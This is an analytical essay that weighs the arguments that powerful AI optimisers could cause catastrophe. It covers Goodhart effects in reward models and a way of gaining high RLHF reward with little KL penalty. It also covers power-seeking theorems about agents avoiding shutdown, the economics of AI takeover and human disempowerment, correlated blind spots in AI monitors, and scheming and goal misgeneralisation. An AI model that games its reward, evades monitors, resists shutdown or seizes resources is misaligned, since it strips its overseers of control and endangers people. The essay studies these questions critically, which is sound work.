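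They call the bad case "catastrophic Goodhart", using "catastrophic" in yet another sense, to mean that the optimisation achieved nothing. Thomas and Kwa's essay points out that if the error is unrelated to quality, selecting for a high score can never leave people worse off, on average, than choosing at random. A random plan from a powerful AI might still be dangerous, but these theorems don't show that optimisation makes it more so.

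Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences, then train a language model on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and no gain in true utility. It can behave as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something the reward model hugely overrates. With the errors in the table, if a model changed its behaviour so that one answer in 100,000 had an error of at least a million, its average reward would rise by about ten points or more. The divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

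Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, by having it score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. A search for texts that would fool the reward model found only small gains. This is mildly reassuring about the reward models of the time, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the models were small. A reward with an upper limit is never strictly heavy-tailed, but it can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range a system can reach.

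Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either, because the errors may depend on quality. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that pushing up a reward model's score eventually made true performance worse, which can't happen if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues think a relation between error and quality probably explains this result. They describe a case where a judge scores excellent and terrible plans perfectly but makes bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the system raises the score it requires, almost all the plans it keeps are middling ones that the judge overrated, and the average quality of the plans it keeps never exceeds 1.

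A reader who reviewed *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also doubted that the errors are independent, because of the problem that Carlsmith's extremal Goodhart argument describes. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still fall for one that a superhuman manipulator wrote. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in real life, and expect more elaborate plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. If so, the effects of capability reinforce one another, because new technology adds plans that people can't judge and a stronger search picks out the ones they misjudge most favourably.

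### Whether anyone else can say no

The discussion so far has assumed that the system is almost alone in the world. Katja Grace objects to this picture in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by rewriting the argument for catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals and can do things no individual could. A goal such as maximising revenue leaves out much that people care about, and corporations seek power to achieve it. By the argument's logic, they should be on course to take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause real harm, but few people expect them to end the human race.

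One could answer that corporations consist of people, who rein them in, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace anticipates this and says that if these are the reasons, the argument about AI has to mention them, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a corporation has many possible actions to choose from and searches them quite well, but needs consent at almost every step. Its employees have to carry out its plans, and some of them will refuse or call a journalist. It also needs customers, lenders and a government that tolerates it. Where the people who would suffer have no say, or don't know what is happening, corporations have made some terrible trades. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades while it poisoned children. This suggests that much of what keeps misaligned organisations in check is other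 people's power to refuse, and that this check is often slow. An AI that needed no employees would escape part of it, though it would still need electricity, chips and somewhere to run.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that she picked the wrong organisations. It points out that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and that we should expect the most powerful organisations to pose the greatest risks, as with AI. Governments also need less consent because they have armies and police, and some have killed millions of their own subjects. This history is less comforting, but it still includes no extinction, and humanity as a whole has never permanently lost control. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who obey him, and rival states limit what he can do abroad.

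Grace also doubts that being cleverer than any individual would give an AI the power to override everyone else. People get most of their power from what society has accumulated and from working together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to build better weapons than a whole society can. The AI may not own property or receive wages, and people can refuse to hire it, let it vote or listen to it. Humans will also have AI tools of their own, so the AI should be compared with people using the best tools available. That contest is much closer than one between the AI and people as they are today.

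The usual reply is that "somewhat more intelligent" describes only a stage. If developers keep building more capable systems, some system or group of systems will eventually not need human consent, and it doesn't help much that earlier ones did. This is partly right, but the capability a system would need rises as other people's defences improve. A single modern warship could have sunk the whole Spanish Armada, but no warship controls the seas today, because other navies have modern warships too. Similarly, banks, armies and power companies that use AI will have better defences as it improves. The reply works only if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, or gain it sooner.

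One reason to expect this is that if a system's abilities grew enormously within a few months, institutions might have no time to adapt. Slower growth would give them time, though they might not use it. How quickly AI spreads through society also matters, and people disagree about this. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for example, disputes the view that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. Slow diffusion would keep AI out of many positions of power for longer, but it would also leave hospitals and water companies relying on old defences while the most advanced developers had much better technology.

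The power to refuse also offers little protection against a gradual handover of decisions, since companies and governments might agree to each step because it improves results they can measure. Grace's comparison of AI to corporations is weaker here, because AI might come to advise a corporation's directors, regulators and customers, whose judgement the corporation itself can't replace.

The remaining hope is that AI systems will keep one another in check. How much this helps depends on how different they are. Suppose three AI monitors inspect every plan, and each misses one dangerous plan in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous plan in a thousand will get past all three. If they are copies of one model, they may miss exactly the same plans, in which case the second and third monitors add nothing. And if the system that proposed the plan is a fourth copy, its objective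 probably contains the same errors as theirs, so the monitors are most likely to approve the plans that those errors cause it to overrate.

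## Weighing what it would cost a powerful system to spare humans

Even a system that could kill everyone unopposed would need a reason to do so. Bostrom gave two in *Superintelligence* (2014): people might threaten the system, and they are made of material it could use. He thought these reasons would apply even to a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi. Their strength depends on what the system would lose by leaving people alone, and on whether it would lose anything by killing them.

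### Means that suit almost any goal

Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to try to survive, keep their goals unchanged, think better, and acquire better technology and more resources, because these means are useful for very different goals. Omohundro drew similar conclusions about his chess robot. Later writers often group most of these means under "power".

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that the argument that an AI would seek resources and technology combines two claims, that these things would be useful to have and that a rational agent would pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't develop advanced technology first, because that would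 delay the milk.

Philosophers have also questioned other parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous version.

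### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each of which gives the agent some reward. An optimal policy is one that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

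Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next step's reward relative to this one's. *V*\* is the most reward it can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which is subtracted because the agent had no control over where it started. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Power is therefore the ability to do well whatever one's goal is. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the state of being switched off for good has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a free choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

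A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with two places to stay, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so most assignments give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If the room had 999 places to stay, 999 of every 1,000 assignments would give it that reason.

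Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, then however we assign the rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them favour the first action as the second. They apply related reasoning to Pac-Man, where a dead player is stuck on one final screen while a living one can still reach thousands of different outcomes. If we keep the rules but change what earns points, most scoring systems still reward staying alive.

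The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. They also note that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some reshufflings of the rewards are more likely than others.

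### From useful power to human disempowerment

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results are much weaker than the case for catastrophe requires. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In his view, predicting catastrophe requires knowing that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. In the theorems, "power" means only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might use that position for something harmless, such as saving the whales.

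He also shows how much depends on the way we count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to make agents safe. But if that reasoning is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, then counting states doesn't tell us what agents will do about shutdown either.

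Thorstad's last objection is that the number of reshufflings that lead to bad behaviour does not show how likely that behaviour is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of wicked reshufflings without making him any more likely to be wicked.

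These are good objections to inferring which goals a trained system will have from the number of goals it could have. They are much weaker against someone who already accepts that the system's objective gives people no weight. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples, and an optimiser with a subset proxy that omits people has none. Thorstad does not accept that the objective would give people no weight, and asks for evidence that training would produce an agent that puts far too little value on human control, or whose other goals could grow large enough to outweigh it.

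Gallow instead assumes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires. He draws them at random, so that the agent is as likely to love any complete history of the world as to hate it. Given two options, it is then equally likely to prefer either. With more than two, some biases appear. The agent is more likely to choose an action with predictable consequences, because the value of a gamble is an average over many histories, and an average is rarely the highest value. It is also somewhat more likely to preserve its desires and to choose actions that give it more choices later. In one illustration, the agent chooses among three options with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent instead of a third each.

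In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best. Plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous, which makes an agent more likely to choose one, but they are also less predictable, which makes it less likely to do so. Gallow says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

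These results depend on how Gallow samples the agent's desires. Whether his agent likes one history is independent of whether it likes another, even if the two differ only in the position of one pebble. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, ranks every history by its number of paperclips, and more metal and energy will raise that number in almost any situation. Gallow's results therefore apply less to a system the more its goal resembles "as much of this as possible".

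In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, meaning one that serves a wide range of other goals. An agent that can choose between outcomes A, B and C is at least as well off, by its own standards, as one that can choose only between A and B. But we can't say whether a choice between A and B is better than a choice between C and D without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, so we often can't predict what an agent will do by assuming it seeks power. The assumption is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can have its favourite. The argument for catastrophe is about such powerful systems, but Tarsney's result doesn't establish whether the agent's favourite outcome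 includes people.

### The price of a little sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say that superintelligent systems will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts that the cost would be tiny and denies that this helps. Suppose a system surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap so that sunlight still reaches us. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and is at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of sunlight that the system would give up is

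π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the 170 billion dollars that the French businessman Bernard Arnault was worth is about 77 dollars. Arnault won't send you 77 dollars just because he could easily afford it. He would have to want to, and Yudkowsky thinks that a system with no interest in people wouldn't want to give up even this much energy for them. The river basin's irrigation system took the hundredth unit of water for the same reason.

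He also expects the system to have a use for all that sunlight, because at least one of its goals will probably have no limit. If a system were content with a small solar panel in the woods, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

Several commenters on the essay disliked the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another thought he would probably pay 77 dollars to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have, which seems more modest than asking for a gift. A third commenter replied that this singles out humans from a vast number of possible beneficiaries. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion requests of this size, and a superintelligence might not consider ours the most deserving.

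Yudkowsky was answering only the claim that the size of the solar system will protect us. He agrees that a system that did care about people could look after them with very few of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for eight billion people. That is roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing food in fields would take much more, because crops turn only a small fraction of sunlight into food.

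But sunlight may be the least of what a system would give up by sparing humans. The Earth contains about half the material in the four rocky planets, so sparing it would matter far more to a system short of rock than to one short of light. A system would also begin on Earth, where it would find its first mines and factories. Sparing people might slow its early growth, and a small delay could set it back more than permanently leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let light reach Earth.

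### When usefulness protects people

Even a system with no regard for people may keep them alive if they are useful. Suppose a town of engineers uses 10 units of energy a year and maintains a power station that gives the system 50. If nothing else can maintain the station, the system gains 40 units a year by supporting the town.

Now suppose robots can do the same work for 4 units. The engineers' work is still worth five times what they consume, but replacing them would save the system 6 units a year. If the robots take 60 units to build, the savings cover that in ten years. A system that plans only a few years ahead might keep the engineers, while one that plans well beyond ten years would replace them. People are therefore safe only as long as no substitute can do their work with fewer resources, however valuable that work is. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could pull carts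 as well as ever when cars arrived, but it was no longer profitable to buy enough hay to keep them all alive.

A system might also keep people because someone else could want them. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store us and sell us to aliens a billion years later. If sparing the Earth took less than a billionth of the system's resources, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a payment as large as everything it owned could make this worthwhile. One commenter compared this to keeping an inherited work of art because a buyer might turn up. But a buyer might be satisfied with a detailed scan of each person, which would take far fewer resources to keep than a living planet.

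### Trading with something better at everything

Optimists sometimes reply that people will always have something to sell. They appeal to *comparative advantage*, an idea associated with the economist David Ricardo, which explains why two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, if an AI system and ten people can each make computer chips or grow wheat, both sides could gain from trade even if the AI is better at both tasks.

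| | Chips in an hour | Baskets of wheat in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 100 | 100 |
| Ten people together | 10 | 100 |

To grow 100 baskets of wheat, the system gives up making 100 chips, while the people give up making only 10. If the system buys 100 baskets from them for 50 chips, it has 50 more chips than if it had grown the wheat itself, and they have 40 more than if they had made chips. The gains would be the same if the system were ten times better at both jobs.

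This works because the system has limited hours. If it can run another copy of itself for an hour on electricity worth 5 chips, then 100 baskets cost it only 5 chips. The people could make 10 chips in the same hour, so they won't sell for less than that, and no price suits both sides. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If food and heating cost the ten people 60 chips an hour, a wage of 50 is better than nothing but not enough to live on.

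The people also need a field. Suppose solar panels there would earn the system a net 500 chips an hour, compared with the 50 it gains by trading. It will take the field unless doing so would lose it more than 450 chips an hour. Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than theft. Yudkowsky makes this point with the European colonists who took Native Americans' land instead of trading peacefully with them. The land was often worth more to the colonists than anything its inhabitants could have sold them.

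### Why a thief might hold back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that theft may not be worthwhile even for a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. His example is a system that wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the system will buy the zinc. If the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The system then has a reason to take only part of the zinc, so that people keep producing in its own territory.

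Thompson next removes the rivals. A single dominant system can seize everything now, or it can tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it seizes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from taxation. Let δ be the value today of receiving one unit next year. Taxation is at least as good for the system when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

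If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the system taxes people as long as δ is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could live indefinitely by making backups. He compares it to a rational autocrat who looks after his subjects because they are his tax base.

The result depends on *s* being smaller than *T*. Thompson assumes this because people who have lost everything will produce less. But if the system could seize the mines and run them with robots, *s* might be 40. Seizure would then bring in more than taxation every year, and people would be unprotected however patient the system was. Thompson replies in a footnote that a superintelligence would have better uses for its thinking than zinc. This is the argument from comparative advantage again, and it fails if the system can easily run more copies of itself.

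In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one chance to rob people, so it has no reason to protect future production. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the system pays in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the system after payment, and ignoring people is worth 8. The system will pay if it values a unit of zinc that arrives later at 0.8 or more of a unit today, and otherwise it will leave people in poverty. This assumes that robbing poor people isn't worth the effort, which is plausible for their zinc but less so for the land they live on.

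Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave it, and the system is impatient. But a cheap substitute for human work would undermine the protection people get from being able to leave and from the system's patience, because no system would then compete for them or wait for their output. He also considers a self-sufficient system that harms people only through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to pollute less. They would have to offer something it wanted and couldn't take. People survive under his rational autocrat but permanently lose control over their future, which is one of the two real-world meanings of catastrophe.

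Matthew Barnett trusts law more than human output to protect people. In his view, a paperclip maximiser could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. AI systems would inherit our laws and customs, and many would need stable property rights to make long-term plans. Each would also expect newer systems to overtake it one day, so it wouldn't want to set a precedent for taking property from those who have become obsolete. People could live comfortably on their capital even if they had no skills that machines needed.

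A takeover might also fail. Suppose a system wants as large a share of the world's resources as possible and expects 20 per cent from lawful trade. If it would get everything by taking over successfully and nothing by failing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. This is a good reason to expect restraint while many systems and institutions can resist. But AI systems could keep the law among themselves while excluding people from its protection, as the colonists did with property law. Barnett's precedent protects us only if robbing humans would make the systems less safe from one another.

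### How a very small regard could be enough

The argument so far assumes that the system gives people no weight. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay urged him to answer Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks a superintelligence might care at least slightly about what happens to us. Christiano points out that humans are often kind, so minds that care about others are clearly possible. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that systems that took over might leave many people alive because doing so would take so few of their resources.

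The effect of a small regard for something depends on the form of the objective. The system that divided 100 units of water between crops and a river could give the river a tenth of the crops' weight. If its score is the crops' water plus a tenth of the river's, the river gets nothing, because each unit adds ten times as much to the score when it goes to the crops. If the objective uses the square root of each amount, the river gets about 1 unit. With logarithms, it gets about 9.

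Let *a* be the weight on the river, *w* the water given to the crops and *r* the water left in the river. At the best division, moving a little water either way gains nothing. If each use is valued by the square root of its water, then 1/√*w* = *a*/√*r*, so *r*/*w* = *a*². If each is valued by the logarithm, then 1/*w* = *a*/*r*, so *r*/*w* = *a*. The same calculation gives the weight the Earth would need to keep its sunlight.

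| Curve for both terms | Water left in the river when its weight is 1/10 | Weight the Earth needs to keep its sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 units | As much per unit of light as the system's other uses |
| Square root | 0.99 units | About 1 part in 47,000 |
| Logarithm | 9.09 units | About 1 part in 2 billion |

If the weight is exactly zero, the river gets nothing on any of these curves, but if it's positive, the river's share can depend as much on the curve as on the weight. In the earlier example, the towns downstream needed three units of water a year to survive. They would get enough with the logarithmic curves but not with the square-root curves, even though the river has a positive weight in both cases.

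The result also depends on whether both terms have diminishing returns. Suppose the system values every unit of water for crops as much as the first, and only its regard for the river is logarithmic. If that regard has a weight of one tenth, the river gets 0.1 units, even when the system has a million units to share out, because another unit is always worth just as much in the fields. A paperclip maximiser that cares slightly about people might likewise leave them no more as its resources grew.

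But perhaps the system cares whether the townspeople survive, not how much water they have. It would then weigh their survival against what the crops would gain from the three units. On the square-root scale, losing those units lowers the crops' score from 10 to 9.85, so the system will save the towns if it values their survival at more than 0.15 points. With sunlight, it would only have to value people's survival at about half a billionth of everything else it wants, even if extra sunlight never becomes less valuable to it. This is the most convincing version of the argument from small regard, because people need only a limited amount to live. Anyone who thinks the system would kill us to save sunlight has to believe that its regard for our survival is almost exactly zero.

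### What small regard may not cover

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that an AI could care about humans a little but not enough to spare them. One commenter imagined an AI that would pay a dollar for your survival while it was taking the Earth apart. Air and food would then be expensive, and a dollar wouldn't buy you a place in an artificial habitat. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the sunlight figure, because what matters is how much the system would have to give up to keep people alive, given everything else it is doing.

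The system might also care about something other than actual people, such as smiles. It might want happy human minds but prefer to make new ones that use less energy, or to keep us as pets. Another commenter worried that an AI that cared about people in the wrong way could do worse than kill them. If the system learned to care about people from human writing, its concern would probably have some connection with real human beings, but a slight connection would not guarantee that it valued the survival of people already alive.

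People could also endanger the system, for example by building a rival. Suppose leaving them free creates a one-in-a-million chance that the system will lose everything. The expected loss is then about 2,200 times the loss from giving up the sunlight. A system with some regard for people might avoid most of this expected loss by letting them live but denying them computers and weapons. They would survive but have no say in what happened to them afterwards.

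A powerful system's industry could kill people even if the system had no wish to harm them. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use on the ground doubled every year, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable before energy use rose much further. A system that cared slightly about people could move its factories into space before that happened, but it would have to start while factories in space were still expensive and those on Earth were still helping it grow.

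## Testing whether trained AI systems optimise in this way

The argument so far assumes that the system is an optimiser with a fixed objective. Developers of modern AI train a system rather than writing an objective into it. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine the system's behaviour, often billions of them, to improve its score on some measure. This process is an optimiser, but the trained system need not be one, just as a key has no goal even though the locksmith who filed it to fit a lock did.

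The argument applies only to a system that chooses actions because they raise some score, including in situations that weren't in its training. A system that only repeats what scored well in the past might do damage, but it wouldn't search for new things to sacrifice.

### Whether a system pursues what its developers rewarded

Textbooks often describe *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards, as a way of producing agents that maximise reward. This description rests on a more general belief that a system trained on an objective will do as well as possible on that objective. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this belief the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* and argue that it is almost certainly false of every real system, for three reasons.

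- *Approximation error.* A network of limited size can't represent the best possible behaviour.
- *Estimation error.* Developers have a limited sample of examples, and the network that does best on the sample usually isn't the one that would do best in the world.
- *Optimisation error.* Training stops before it finds the best settings, even for the sample.

Suppose a program identifies insects in photographs. The best possible program would mislabel 1 per cent of them, because some are too blurred to identify. The best network of the chosen size would mislabel 3 per cent, the network that does best on the training photographs 8 per cent, and the network that training actually produces 9 per cent. The 8-point gap between the trained network and the best possible program then consists of 2 points of approximation error, 5 of estimation error and 1 of optimisation error. Estimation error can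 be systematic. Maier and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate insects with leaves and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background.

They also claim that none of the three errors can be negative, which isn't quite right. Engineers sometimes stop training early because the resulting network does worse on the training photographs but better on new ones. If such a network mislabelled 7 per cent of new photographs, the optimisation error would be −1. Their conclusion still stands, because the total can't fall below zero and would reach zero only with extraordinary luck.

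But most errors of this kind are plain incompetence. A program that mistakes a beetle for a leaf isn't pursuing a goal. The argument for catastrophe depends on errors that together amount to the skilful pursuit of a different goal.

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, has explained how that could happen. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes inside the robot came just before it, probably those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later finds out how the button works, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that presses buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Some theorems guarantee that a learning agent ends up maximising reward, but Turner points out that they assume conditions no real robot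 could meet, such as trying every possible action, which would soon destroy it. He adds that selecting for something doesn't generally produce a creature that wants it. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but many of their descendants use contraception.

Turner was writing about one family of learning algorithms. He has since acknowledged that language models may be different, because they read about rewards and graders before anyone starts rewarding them, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the essayist Gwern disagrees with Turner more broadly, and thinks that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

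This dispute affects the first premise less than one might expect, because the robot's objective omits things people care about on either view. If its goal is to have the button pressed, as Gwern's view implies, the objective omits nearly everything people care about. It would still omit the welfare of the cat asleep in the cardboard box if the goal were to put rubbish in bins, as Turner's view implies. Turner expects trained agents to pursue something that correlated with reward in training, so his argument mainly undermines the hope of learning what a system pursues by reading the objective its developers wrote down.

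An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the edge. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the reward which one the agent had learned. The agent still ran and jumped well, so incompetence doesn't explain the result, but it may have learned a habit of running right rather than a goal of reaching the edge. An agent with that goal would look for a way round an obstacle it had never seen, while one with only the habit would run into it.

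Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a learned goal can be dangerous without resembling the one its developers intended. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare an AI with a skilled driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you want to go. They also imagine an AI that makes titanium cubes. It understands itself completely and could rewrite itself to want happiness, but it doesn't because it would then make fewer cubes. This is a good answer to people who expect a clever machine to notice that its goal is silly, but it gives no reason to think that training produces such machines.

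*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's whole case relies on parables and an analogy with evolution, and offers no theory that data could refute. This is a fair objection to the prediction that everyone will die, but a less fair one to the narrower claim that a system can learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, because the coin experiment could have refuted that claim and didn't.

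### Whether it has a goal at all

A system that learned the wrong goal would still be an optimiser, but Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that trained systems have goals in the sense the argument about optimisers needs. They mainly criticise a separate argument that AI systems will become *schemers*, which behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. Its premise is that a schemer could have almost any final goal, whereas a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one. Its conclusion is that there are more possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

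They reply with a parody. Suppose researchers train a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 worked examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the functions that get all 992 right also get most of the other sums right. By the same reasoning, the network should almost never learn to add, yet in practice networks do learn to add from such examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though the internal settings of some are very close to those of the networks it finds.

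So we can't find out what training will produce by counting what it could produce. (Thorstad makes a similar point about counting the ways to reshuffle an agent's rewards.) But the new sums were of the same kind as those in the examples. Langosco's agent would also have passed such a test, since it reached the coin whenever the coin was in its usual place. The addition example is therefore better evidence of how a system behaves in familiar situations than of what it would do with options nobody has had before.

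Belrose and Pope also hold that a trained system is a large collection of habits triggered by different situations, and that a "goal" is only a convenient summary of its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's pond the small black dots are flies, so evolution did not favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think that the puzzle has no precise answer and that the frog doesn't need one, because it gets fed either way. That seems right as long as the dots are flies, but if someone threw black beads into the pond, a frog that snapped at any small black dot would sometimes catch beads instead of food.

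Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that uses a language model to generate a number of operation plans, uses a second program to estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They think even a strong version wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery, because the second program learned from past medical plans, and nothing in those would make it rate blackmail as especially safe. The system would be more likely to find a plan that confuses the program, such as one that tells staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

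Suppose that one draft in 10,000 is an endless-cleaning plan, and that such a plan always gets the best score.

| Drafts the system compares | Chance that it picks endless cleaning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

Blackmail doesn't appear however many drafts are produced, so the example supports Belrose and Pope's point. But the patient still needs an operation, which the score left out and a stronger search sacrificed, much as the irrigation system sacrificed the river. The example supports the claim that optimisers sacrifice what their objectives omit, and casts doubt only on the claim that they do so by seizing power. It also helps that someone at the hospital would soon notice the missing operation.

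### Arguments from coherence

An older argument is that capable systems will have goals because it would be foolish not to. Suppose a trader would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. After all three swaps, he has an apple again and is three pence poorer. If an agent's preferences avoid this kind of trap and satisfy a few other conditions, theorems show that it acts as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

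Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this tells us almost nothing. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising one doesn't show that a system has goals. Our trader, for example, may simply like bananas at noon, cherries at one o'clock and apples at two, and a stone maximises a utility function that rewards lying still. The comment accepts the logic but says that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

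The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines the argument premise by premise and concludes that it fails. One condition in the theorems, *continuity*, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you accept some small enough risk of C for the chance to get A instead of B. An agent that refuses every such risk might pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of C. That may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and nobody has shown that such an agent must suffer one.

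Bales also doubts that avoiding traps is worth the effort. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can lead them to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet they survive fierce competition because few people are in a position to exploit this. Calculating expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world takes an unmanageable amount of computation, and a system could use its computation to learn about the stock market instead. He allows that competition may push AI systems *towards* maximising, particularly where others would really exploit them. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a similar idea against Shah. A push in one direction is much less than the argument for catastrophe assumes, since we can't infer from it how far a system will go.

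Commercial incentives give a better reason to expect AI systems to have goals. Companies want agents that can complete long projects, and they can train them by rewarding finished work. Such training will remove a tendency to swap fruit in circles, because an agent that keeps doing this never finishes. It will also remove fixed routines if every project has different obstacles. Training of this kind favours systems that keep track of a result and find new ways to reach it, so the first premise becomes more plausible as tasks get longer and developers grade more of them by outcome.

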